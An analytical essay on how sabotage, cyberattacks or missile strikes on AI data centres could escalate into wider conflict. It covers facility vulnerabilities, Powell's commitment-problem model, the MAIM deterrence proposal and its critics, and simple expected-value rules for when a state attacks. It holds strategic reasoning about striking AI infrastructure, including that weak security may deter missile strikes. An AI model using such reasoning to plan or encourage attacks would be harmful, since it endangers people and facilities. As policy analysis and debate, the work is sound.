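# Escalation risks in multipolar AI competition: sabotage of AI facilities, retaliation and accidental conflict

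## AI facilities, the parties that compete, and what escalation means

Governments increasingly treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, and a fairly small number of very large facilities produce it. A rival can spy on these facilities, sabotage them or bomb them. Escalation risk here is the risk that a limited attack on such a facility, or an accident that looks like an attack, leads to retaliation and a wider conflict. The competition is multipolar if three or more parties can each affect its outcome on their own, and it is an open question whether that makes the danger worse. In *AI Sovereignty*, a model of how states compete over AI, Clancy and Naugle (2026) recall that many of the risks were still hypothetical when they began work in January 2026. By March Iranian drones had hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and by the autumn Russia and Ukraine were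 striking each other's data centres.

### What an AI data centre is and why it is exposed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies train and run these systems in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. This hardware consists of graphics processors or custom chips, and "compute" usually means these chips and the processing they supply.

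The largest AI data centers need as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first as of November, with capacity for about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch's capacity figures are outside estimates, and it estimates that about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

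Such a site depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, according to Clancy and Naugle. Plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another, since chips cannot run without power or cooling. Vogt and Kollars (2026), writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, report that a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Almost all of that power turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove for as long as the chips run, and some large sites use as much as 5 million gallons of water a day. Data links connect the site to its users, and backup generators cover ordinary blackouts. Staff are also a bottleneck, because training more of them takes a state time and a lot of money. The term "AI facility" therefore includes research sites, chip plants and dedicated power supplies as well as data centres.

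Large AI data centers are hard to defend because they are big and cannot be moved, and hard to replace because they are expensive, as Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026). Most sit above ground and are difficult to hide. Epoch AI finds and measures them from satellite images and building permits, so a hostile intelligence service can presumably do at least as well. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the construction cost in the tens of billions of dollars. Some owners also cannot buy the same chips again. Martin expects Russia to struggle to replace the American-designed processors in the Yandex sites that Ukraine struck.

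Building AI data centres underground is a poor defence against attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and deterrence, estimates that underground construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost into the several hundreds of billions, while insiders and hackers would remain a threat. Operators have not planned for attack from the air either. Their precautions mostly serve to keep intruders out and to keep services running when equipment fails, according to Stokel-Walker in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Scientific American article that Interfax-Ukraine carried in translation. However, he also reports that when a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data centre in September 2026, only about one in twenty of the hosting company's customers were affected, because the company had reserved capacity in three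 other countries. Ordinary web hosting can be moved this way, but no reserve site exists for work that needs a gigawatt of specialised chips.

### Training sites and sites that serve users

Training is the long computation that produces a model from data. Serving, or inference, is running the finished model to answer requests. Training draws power heavily and steadily for long stretches, while the load from serving rises and falls with demand. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that serving benefits from being close to users, because delay matters to them, whereas a training run can go almost anywhere with enough electricity.

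The same chips can usually both train AI models and run them for users. Some sites specialise, but an owner who has paid for tens of thousands of chips has good reason to keep them in use for whichever job is needed. Epoch notes that a facility can run many workloads in parallel or divide its capacity among users, and Martin reports that two of the Yandex sites both train AI and host everyday cloud services. The technical gap between the two jobs is also narrowing. Systems that carry out long tasks for a user need far more computation per request than a chatbot did, and Clancy and Naugle describe their demands as approaching those of training. Research makes the two jobs still harder to separate, since developers constantly run models to improve the next ones.

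An attacker who wants only to stop a training run may also cut off banks and payment services, as the strikes in the Gulf did. The victim cannot easily tell from the damage whether the attacker was targeting the training run or the financial services.

### The range of hostile acts

Sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption short of open war, whether by insiders, cyberattack or physical means. A kinetic attack uses physical force, such as missiles, bombs or armed drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a deterrence regime in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. As part of its case for MAIM, the paper arranges the options in rising order, from espionage up to kinetic attack and then broader hostilities. These steps differ considerably in how much the victim sees and can undo.

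| Act | In general terms | How visible | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Theft of plans, or of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Low; the victim may never find out | Nothing breaks, but nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Covert sabotage | Tampering that makes a system or its training go quietly wrong | Low by design; it resembles a fault or a disappointing result | Fair, if the victim finds it and has clean copies; the lost time is gone |
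| Overt cyberattack | Open disruption of a site or of the utilities it needs | The disruption is plain, its author often is not | Usually good, if the equipment survives |
| Kinetic attack | Physical destruction of buildings or equipment | High, to the press and foreign governments as well as the victim | Poor; rebuilding needs money, time and new chips |

Visibility is separate from attribution, which means deciding who carried out an attack and with what confidence. Everyone can see that a drone has set a building on fire and still disagree about who sent it. The order of the rows in the table is also less firm than it looks. A stolen model may shift the balance between two states more than a damaged roof does, even though the theft is less visible.

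The political gap between the lower rows and the last one is large. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on the strategic options for advanced AI, judges that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from US-China relations at the time, and notes that even past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. The strikes of 2026 fit that pattern because they came in wars already under way, so they are weak evidence of what a state at peace would be willing to do.

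### What escalation means

Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or in the range of its targets, places or parties. *Dangerous Thresholds*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2008, adds that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. If a government regards its main training site as part of the national defence, an attack on the site is therefore an escalation even if the attacker saw the site differently.

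Few of those thresholds are known for AI facilities. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for an American strategy to deter theft, sabotage and coercion against AI systems and infrastructure, with commitments to specific responses, and describes the lack of one as a significant gap.

*Dangerous Thresholds* compares escalation to a climber on a treacherous slope, with the worst outcome at the bottom, rather than to the ladder that strategists have long used. The study argues that people climb ladders deliberately, whereas states can slip into more violent conflict without meaning to. It also argues that nobody can say for certain which of two dissimilar acts is the higher rung.

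Two of the standard terms describe the direction of the change. Vertical escalation raises the intensity, through new weapons or new categories of target: two states that have hacked each other's data centres for months turn to missiles. Horizontal escalation widens the conflict to new places or parties, as when a state whose data centre has burned down strikes one that its enemy's ally operates in a third country. Plenty of acts do both at once. (Retaliation in kind, a response against the same type of target as the one attacked, may do neither, if both sides see it as merely evening the score.)

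The more useful distinction is how the escalation comes about.

Escalation is deliberate when a party knowingly raises the stakes. For example, a government might bomb a rival's training site to show that it will hit other sites next. RAND calls this motive suggestive because the purpose is to send a signal. The motive would be instrumental if the government simply wanted the site out of action.

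Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. For example, a state might disable a data centre to slow a rival's commercial AI research, unaware that the rival's armed forces analyse satellite images there. RAND's leading historical case is Korea in 1950, where United Nations forces advanced north after their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention. China had tried to signal that it intended to enter the war, but its signals were too subtle, and it did not realise that Washington had missed them.

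Accidental escalation starts with an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. For example, a drone bound for a naval base could go off course and crash into a data centre. In August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

The difference between deliberate and unintended escalation matters because threats can deter only deliberate escalation. They cannot stop a government from taking a step it does not know it is taking, and a display of force that discourages a deliberate attack may make an accident more likely. One kind of escalation can also lead to the other, as when an accident provokes a deliberate reprisal the same day.

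There is a reasonable case that people worry too much about accidental conflict, because truly inadvertent wars are rare. According to an analysis published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), history offers few examples of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. Unintended steps can still occur within a war or crisis, as they did in Korea and the Blitz. An earlier CNAS piece (2022) defines escalation risk as the probability of a stronger or wider enemy response together with its consequence, and by that definition a rare event can still be a serious risk.

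Preventive and pre-emptive attacks differ in the reason for striking first. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a state destroys a half-built training campus because of what the rival might do with it in three years. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike, as when it knocks out a data centre that it expects to direct a cyberattack within hours. The distinction matters legally and politically because pre-emptive self-defence is a long-accepted principle and preventive war is not. Governments therefore have an incentive to blur it. *Hitting First*, a University of Pittsburgh Press book, describes the dispute over the US National Security Strategy of 2002, which critics saw as a reckless break with established doctrine and defenders saw as a timely adaptation of pre-emptive self-defence. Writing on AI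 often blurs the distinction too. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "preemptive attack" for an attack on a superintelligence project that is still under construction, which would ordinarily be called preventive.

### The parties in late 2026

The United States and China compete at the frontier of AI. Most of the large sites that Epoch tracks are in the United States. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, but that the United States would keep its lead in total compute. That lead was still wide in November 2026, when Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

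Host states provide land, energy and often money. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the prominent case, planning a 5-gigawatt campus that would be one of the largest outside the United States. Six unnamed people told Reuters that the UAE has been quietly revising those plans since the Iran war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Saudi Arabia has a similar agreement with Washington, and Johor in Malaysia has drawn both American and Chinese firms. Brookings warns that a host could gain leverage over the United States in a diplomatic dispute, and that Washington could end up with new security commitments to defend what its companies built abroad. Taiwan matters because much of the world's advanced chip manufacturing is there, so a conflict over the island would affect every developer that buys those chips.

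The parties also include states that can attack, whatever their own standing in AI, as Iran, Russia and Ukraine all showed in 2026. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reported from Moscow that Russia's defence ministry had claimed another strike, on a data centre in Dnipro, on 2 December. The extent of the damage was still unclear.

Private companies own most of the targets, which makes it harder to say whom an attack has hit. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user, so a strike there would destroy one company's property and halt another's work. Iran has treated companies as parties in their own right by declaring eighteen large technology firms legitimate military targets. In Russia, President Putin has ordered private data centres to set aside 10% of their capacity for possible government use, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone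 strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*. An attacker could cite that decree as grounds for treating any of those data centres as a state asset.

On one view, only the United States and China are competing at the frontier, and the evidence for that is good. Martin reports that a Kremlin-aligned university puts Russia as much as three to five years behind both. Russia's largest data centre, the Kaluga site that Ukraine hit, has a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. That is about a sixteenth of New Carlisle's capacity. Even China is short of hardware. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its chip output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Countries behind China are further still from the frontier, and those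 that host data centres or make chips are supporting other countries' efforts. If so, the contest that matters is between Washington and Beijing, and the theory of deterrence between two superpowers may fit it tolerably well.

That argument is strong on who could win, but it is much less useful for judging who could start a fight, because AI facilities cost far more than the means of attacking them. Iran is nowhere near the frontier of AI, yet its drones put American-owned data centres out of service. Clancy and Naugle also expect more states to want AI they control, which would add targets even if it added no serious contender.

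## Theory: why a state might attack a rival's AI project

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should be able to agree on a similar outcome without fighting and share what the war would have destroyed. Political scientists call their failure to do so the inefficiency puzzle of war. The answer most relevant to AI, from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), is that a deal that suits both sides exists, but nobody can make the side growing stronger keep to it.

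### Preventive war as a commitment problem

Powell starts from a simple model in which two states bargain over territory. Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy 20% of the value. A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, so it will accept an offer of 0.48. State B then keeps 0.52, whereas fighting would bring it only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The 0.2 difference is the value the war would have destroyed. However strong A is, B gains that amount by making the offer instead of fighting, so in this model two states that know each other's strength never fight.

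Much of the research on war attributes it to states' uncertainty about each other's strength. They bluff and misjudge each other, and one side offers too little to avoid a fight. Powell accepts that this happens but doubts that it explains every war. In the 1930s, Britain did not know how much Hitler wanted, and it joined France in making ever larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more certain that it faced a state it was unwilling to satisfy, and that certainty brought war closer.

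A shift in power can lead to war even when there is no uncertainty. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year for four years, and a war this year would decide who owns it for the whole period but would again reduce the yield by 20%. The rising state would win with probability 0.3 this year but 0.9 from next year on. If they fight now, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year, or 2.24 in all, and the rising state can expect 0.96 in all. Both would do better with a lasting 60/40 split in the declining state's favour, which gives the declining state 2.4 and the rising state 1.6.

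But this split will not last. From next year the rising state could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year by fighting, so it will no longer accept 0.4, and the declining state can count on only 0.28 a year. Even if the declining state takes the entire yield this year, it gets a total of 1 + 3 × 0.28 = 1.84 from peace. It expects 2.24 from war, so it attacks, even though neither side is mistaken about anything.

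According to Powell, if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the side that was once weak is certain to want to break its promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state may sincerely want to give a guarantee and the declining state may want to accept it, but both know that it will be worthless once the rising state dominates. Powell shows that the same mechanism also lies behind pre-emptive attacks, where the advantage comes from striking first. He also describes a financial motive. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may prefer one attempt at removing a threat to paying indefinitely. A government that can't afford to keep matching a rival's data centres might reason the same way.

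An AI project fits this model if it could shift power far enough and fast enough. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it could, and that promises would not help. Russia, they argue, would not be reassured by an American promise to use artificial superintelligence (ASI, or AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks) only for peaceful purposes. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether the United States could solve this by building its AI systems with a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments and an instruction to block any new AI that lacks the rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint. A rival would also need a way to verify that the rule was in place, which is itself a commitment problem.

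### A rule for the decision

The motive for preventive war does not settle when a state would act on it. A simple rule brings out what the decision depends on. The state attacks a rival's AI project if

s · q · L > C

Here s is the chance that the attack works, and q is the chance that the project, if left alone, gives the rival a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. L is the loss the state would suffer in that case, and C is the expected cost of retaliation. The left side is the loss the state expects to avert by attacking.

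Let s = 0.5 and L = 100. Suppose the victim would retaliate with probability 0.3, and its retaliation would cause the attacker a loss of 50, so that C = 0.3 × 50 = 15. If the state's leaders believe q is 0.2, the left side is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 and they hold back. If they believe q is 0.4, the left side is 20 and they attack. The threshold for q is C / (s · L), which here is 15/50, or 0.3.

The rival's data centre, staff and plans can be the same in both cases, with only the other government's estimate changing. That estimate could change because of a new intelligence report, a change of advisers, or a company executive's speech about how close the breakthrough is.

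A higher chance of retaliation raises C. If the victim would retaliate with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3, C rises to 25 and the state holds back even at q = 0.4. A war already under way lowers C, because the two sides are already suffering many of the losses that once restrained them. If an attack on a data centre would add only 5 to those losses, the tipping point falls to 0.1. Delaney similarly argues that once fighting had broken out in Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish.

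The rule compares attacking now only with never attacking, although governments can often wait and learn more. It also ignores the possibility that a successful attack averts only part of the loss. Nobody has measured L, so two officials who agree on every fact could still choose different values for it and reach opposite conclusions.

### What MAIM proposes

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025. The paper proposes a sabotage regime, MAIM, that is supposed to deter states from bidding for AI dominance by making them expect sabotage.

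The case for it rests partly on the premise that a state with sole access to superintelligence could dominate all others, because it would develop new weapons faster than any rival and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Another premise is that the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's AI-assisted research and argue that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. A recursion could also leave no state in control of the result, which would give even allies a reason to object.

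The last premise is that rivals are able to interfere. Frontier projects depend on exposed data centres and fragile chip supplies, and most AI companies have weak security. Defending these projects would take time and effort that developers would rather spend on staying ahead.

The threats escalate in steps. At each step, the state signals greater alarm and warns that worse may follow, while leaving room to negotiate. Delaney describes a longer scale, from milder actions through assassinations of researchers and missile strikes to high-altitude nuclear detonations, and he expects the likelihood to drop steeply as the actions become more severe.

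*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. The paper also recommends MAIM and proposes measures to make it more stable. Critics have complained that the paper doesn't clearly separate the description from the recommendation. The complaint has some merit, since a government could believe that sabotage is likely and still think it a terrible idea.

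Delaney tests the descriptive claim by breaking it into three steps, with the United States as leader and China as the possible attacker. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold.

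These are one researcher's judgements, and the steps depend on each other. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. He does not calculate the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, but his estimates put it at about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Escalation is most likely in this outcome, which on his estimates is about two-thirds as likely as the one in which MAIM works.

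### Dominance, and whether leaders would believe in it

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether superintelligence would bring dominance. Capabilities may advance without a sudden jump, so that no country gets far ahead. In April 2025, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. A country that falls behind could also steal the leader's model, and nuclear-armed states could probably protect enough of their weapons to keep a credible deterrent. They therefore think q in the decision rule is lower than MAIM's supporters assume.

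Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of months might widen once AI research ran at machine speed. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, adds that stealing a model is arguably itself a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would then be a fairly peaceful substitute for an attack, at least while security stays poor. But it may not be enough for China, which has far less compute to run a stolen model.

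Nobody can settle this dispute before superintelligence exists, but governments' beliefs about it can be enough to cause escalation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that fears of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if those fears were unjustified.

But leaders may not believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence or experience of it. Such disbelief makes preventive war less likely, but it could also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical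 than their American counterparts that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security services will take the matter seriously. They argue that these services spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake, and that because many American analysts already know the arguments, it is safest to assume Chinese analysts do too. Their case about preparation is convincing, and agencies probably will draw up options for attacking data centres. But analysts' views on intelligence recursion won't decide whether a president or a politburo would use those options against a nuclear power.

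Rendall and colleagues do not assume that disbelief will always prevent an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. If they are right, the danger of an attack would not grow steadily as AI improves. Leaders might ignore the threat from a rival's AI for years and then become convinced of it within weeks, when they have the least time to check what they have been told.

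### Whether rivals can see the decisive moment

MAIM works only if states can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI development. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that they often cannot. Chips, data centres and power supplies are easiest to watch, but they are unreliable signs of progress. Better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much, and satellite images do not show them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less and needed far less infrastructure than American frontier models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

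Speed makes the problem worse, because a developer might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's intelligence service understood what had happened. The service would also have to watch many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen developing frontier AI in the United States alone. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which helps foreign analysts, but he thinks their laboratories are harder to infiltrate.

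Espionage can also increase the mistrust it is meant to reduce. An agent with enough access to judge a rival's progress can usually steal the work too, so the victim cannot tell whether the intruder came to monitor the project or to copy it. A state that fears sabotage has strong reason to hide its progress and spread false reports that it is behind, which teaches its rival to distrust reassuring evidence.

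Arnold distinguishes false negatives, in which a state misses a real breakthrough and a rival becomes dominant, from false positives, in which it mistakes something innocent for a threat. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence. The United States would then resort to sabotage, and China might retaliate. Because a false negative could be fatal to the state, its leaders have reason to accept a high rate of false positives.

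The worked example shows how little evidence a false positive might need. A belief of 0.2 that the rival's project will bring dominance means odds of one to four, and the tipping point of 0.3 means odds of three to seven. A piece of evidence would raise the belief from 0.2 to 0.3 if it were only about 1.7 times as likely when the threat is real as when it is not. Chip purchases, a sudden drop in published research and the transfer of scientists to an unnamed site could each be that strong, although each also has many ordinary explanations.

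Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if the other thinks a breakthrough is near, and concludes that it must attack first. This adds a pre-emptive motive to the preventive one. A state might attack a rival's project because it fears an attack on its own, even if it doubts that the rival's project would ever succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they deny that MAIM is to blame, because states would have just as little visibility in a race without deterrence. They also say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to detect it and respond. To improve visibility, they propose that states let each other verify what their data centres are doing.

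Although the blindness comes from the technology rather than the proposal, a state that has prepared its sabotage options and announced that it will use them can act on a mistaken report more quickly than one that has done neither. Verification would reduce that risk if states accepted it, but Britain's experience before 1939 suggests that it would not always calm them. Finding an ordinary cloud service would push q towards zero, but finding a fleet of AI systems designing their successors would push it well past any tipping point.

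### Vague red lines and doubtful threats

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI development has no obvious equivalent. Wildeford and Delaney expect the leading state to advance in small steps, each with somewhat larger training runs and somewhat more automation, and none dramatic enough to justify an attack. MAIM's supporters propose a recursion as the trigger, but that may also arrive gradually. Rendall and colleagues say its early stages are arguably visible already, since AI coding agents now do a crucial share of AI engineering.

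David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises the opposite worry. As Hendrycks and Khoja report his argument, a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to react, and so be useless as a red line. They answer that transparency would at least let states agree on earlier triggers with a wider margin. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot.

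Both examples show that vague threats can work, but they are easier cases than AI. Everyone involved would recognise a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border as a distinct, hostile event, but many people regard training a larger model as normal business. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if the line is unclear, early and limited sabotage can show the rival that it has crossed it. That depends on the rival interpreting the sabotage correctly, and it might not, just as Washington missed China's warnings over Korea in 1950.

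The threat must also be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance later than nuclear war now. If American leaders expect this, they will assume the threat is a bluff. They already have some reason to, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, as Delaney recalls.

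MAIM's supporters rely on gradual pressure to solve this. China could start with cyberattacks rather than missiles, and each step would make its threat of the next more credible. But governments that have publicly carried out several threats can find it hard to stop.

Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues have a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses roughly as much by giving up its AI project as by carrying on and having rivals destroy it, and the rivals might fail. On that reasoning, the state might as well carry on, because a threat deters only when defying it leaves a state worse off than giving in.

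Hendrycks and Khoja offer two answers. First, they want states to aim their threats at especially dangerous methods, above all recursion, so that a developer who complies can still build and sell other AI. Complying then means giving up much less than the whole programme, which largely answers the objection, provided that rivals can tell the methods apart. Second, they argue that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would show the rest of the world what it intended. But deterrence would already have failed by then, and the "sober next steps" that they leave to other states could well include war.

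### Comparing AI sabotage with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes MAD, mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney, who draw partly on the RAND critique, list seven conditions that made MAD work. An attack is a clear red line, the victim sees it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's weapons survive, are almost certain to get through, and do not act on their own. Both sides also understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that, for AI sabotage, each of these conditions is either missing or may be missing.

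Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the comparison was mainly a teaching aid. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to disable a project before it becomes dangerous, so MAIM does not require forces that survive a first strike. They also think MAIM does not require attribution, because a state may fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. The defender replying beneath the article adds that Wildeford and Delaney sometimes discuss attacks carried out by AI, when MAIM is about attacks on AI projects. A missile is usually much easier to trace than an AI-run cyberattack.

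The reply successfully defends MAIM's logic, but it makes the proposal look more dangerous. Under MAD, peace lasts because nobody carries out the threat, whereas MAIM allows for attacks as part of its normal operation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to the continuing American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which has involved repeated use of force. That comparison involves one nuclear power acting against a state without nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond to the same treatment. Sabotage may deter the builder of an AI project even if the builder can't identify the saboteur, but the builder will still want to punish someone.

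MAD has held for decades, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify more reliably.

### How much time an attack would buy

A successful attack would probably delay a project rather than end it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training to other sites, and that distributed training may make any single site less important. Researchers would also keep what they had learned.

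Growth in the number of chips limits the delay further. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attacker destroys 90% of it. The country was due to add as many chips over the next year as it had before the attack, so if construction went ahead as planned, it would be back at its old level within about eleven months. After three years it would be only about two months behind its original schedule, although it would have lost the research planned for the missing chips. Assuming that construction stays on schedule is optimistic, because private investors might refuse to pay for buildings that a foreign air force has just shown it can hit, and the government might have to pay instead.

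Destroying chip plants would do more lasting damage because it cuts off future supply. It works best early, while most of the chips a project needs do not yet exist, but at that stage there is little evidence that the project is dangerous. By the time the evidence is strong, the chips are already in the data centres. The victim can also seize its remaining compute and give it to the leading developer, so a limited attack could leave the most advanced project with more chips than before.

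An attack that merely delays the project averts only part of the loss. If it averts half, the tipping point in the worked example doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and a state that would have attacked at q = 0.4 would not attack. But a state that does attack will face the same decision again a year or two later, against a rival that is angrier and better prepared.

MAIM's defenders see sabotage as a way to delay superintelligence, not to stop it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, long enough to be useful if governments negotiated in the meantime. A delay of months may be achievable, but the argument depends more on the negotiations. It assumes that two states would agree on intrusive inspections shortly after one had damaged the other's most valuable industry. Such an agreement seems more likely after a quiet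 cyberattack than after an air raid.

### When stronger defences leave only open force

A developer that fears sabotage will try to protect itself, for example by vetting its staff, cutting its systems off from the internet and guarding its models more closely. These steps work mainly against covert attacks, which are the least likely to start a war. If these defenses succeed, a state determined to stop the project may have no option left but physical force.

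The decision rule shows how this could happen. The table uses L = 100 and a belief of q = 0.4. It repeats the earlier figures for a kinetic attack and adds invented ones for covert sabotage.

| Option | Chance of success (s) | Expected cost of retaliation (C) | Expected gain (s·q·L − C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage, weak defences | 0.3 | 3 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| Covert sabotage, strong defences | 0.05 | 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
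| Kinetic attack | 0.5 | 15 | 20 − 15 = 5 |

The state prefers covert sabotage while the developer's defences against it are weak. Once those defences are strong, covert sabotage is no longer worth trying and a kinetic attack becomes the state's best choice, so a developer that protects itself from hackers also makes a missile attack more likely.

Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, because successful cyberattacks make kinetic strikes less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise states to avoid forms of hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

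Deliberately weak security is a serious risk, however, because it exposes a project to criminals and terrorists as well as to a cautious rival government, and anyone who can sabotage a model's training may also be able to steal the model. The table does not hold for every state either. If the expected loss from retaliation for a kinetic attack were 25 rather than 15, the state with no covert option would do nothing. Wildeford and Delaney describe this alternative, in which the United States protects its projects and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

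Hardening also takes time, and a rival can watch it happen. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that a state could threaten to attack any project that tries to build a large underground data centre. By Powell's logic, such a threat might be serious because a finished bunker would shift power to the builder by making its AI project much harder to stop, and the builder cannot credibly promise to use it only for harmless work. If building underground takes several times as long as building on the surface, the rival has years to attack before it loses the chance.

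## Theory: how a limited attack is misread or answered in kind

When a government's largest training site fails, the government at first knows very little about why. It has to decide whether anyone attacked the site and what they were after, whether more attacks are coming, what kind of target the site was, and how much it has lost. A mistake about any of these can make a limited attack, or no attack at all, look like grounds for war. A government with several rivals must also work out which of them was responsible, but one with a single rival can still easily get the other questions wrong.

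### Attack or accident

Large data centres sometimes fail by accident. Suppose that each month a training site has a 5% chance of a major accidental failure and a 1% chance of one caused by sabotage. Over a hundred months, that would mean about five accidental failures and one caused by sabotage. When the site fails, the chance that sabotage caused it is therefore 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%.

Now suppose the site fails during a crisis, when leaders put the monthly chance of sabotage at 10%. The probability that sabotage caused the failure becomes 10 / (10 + 5), or about 67%. Leaders now turn to the military over the same failure that they would have asked engineers to investigate outside a crisis.

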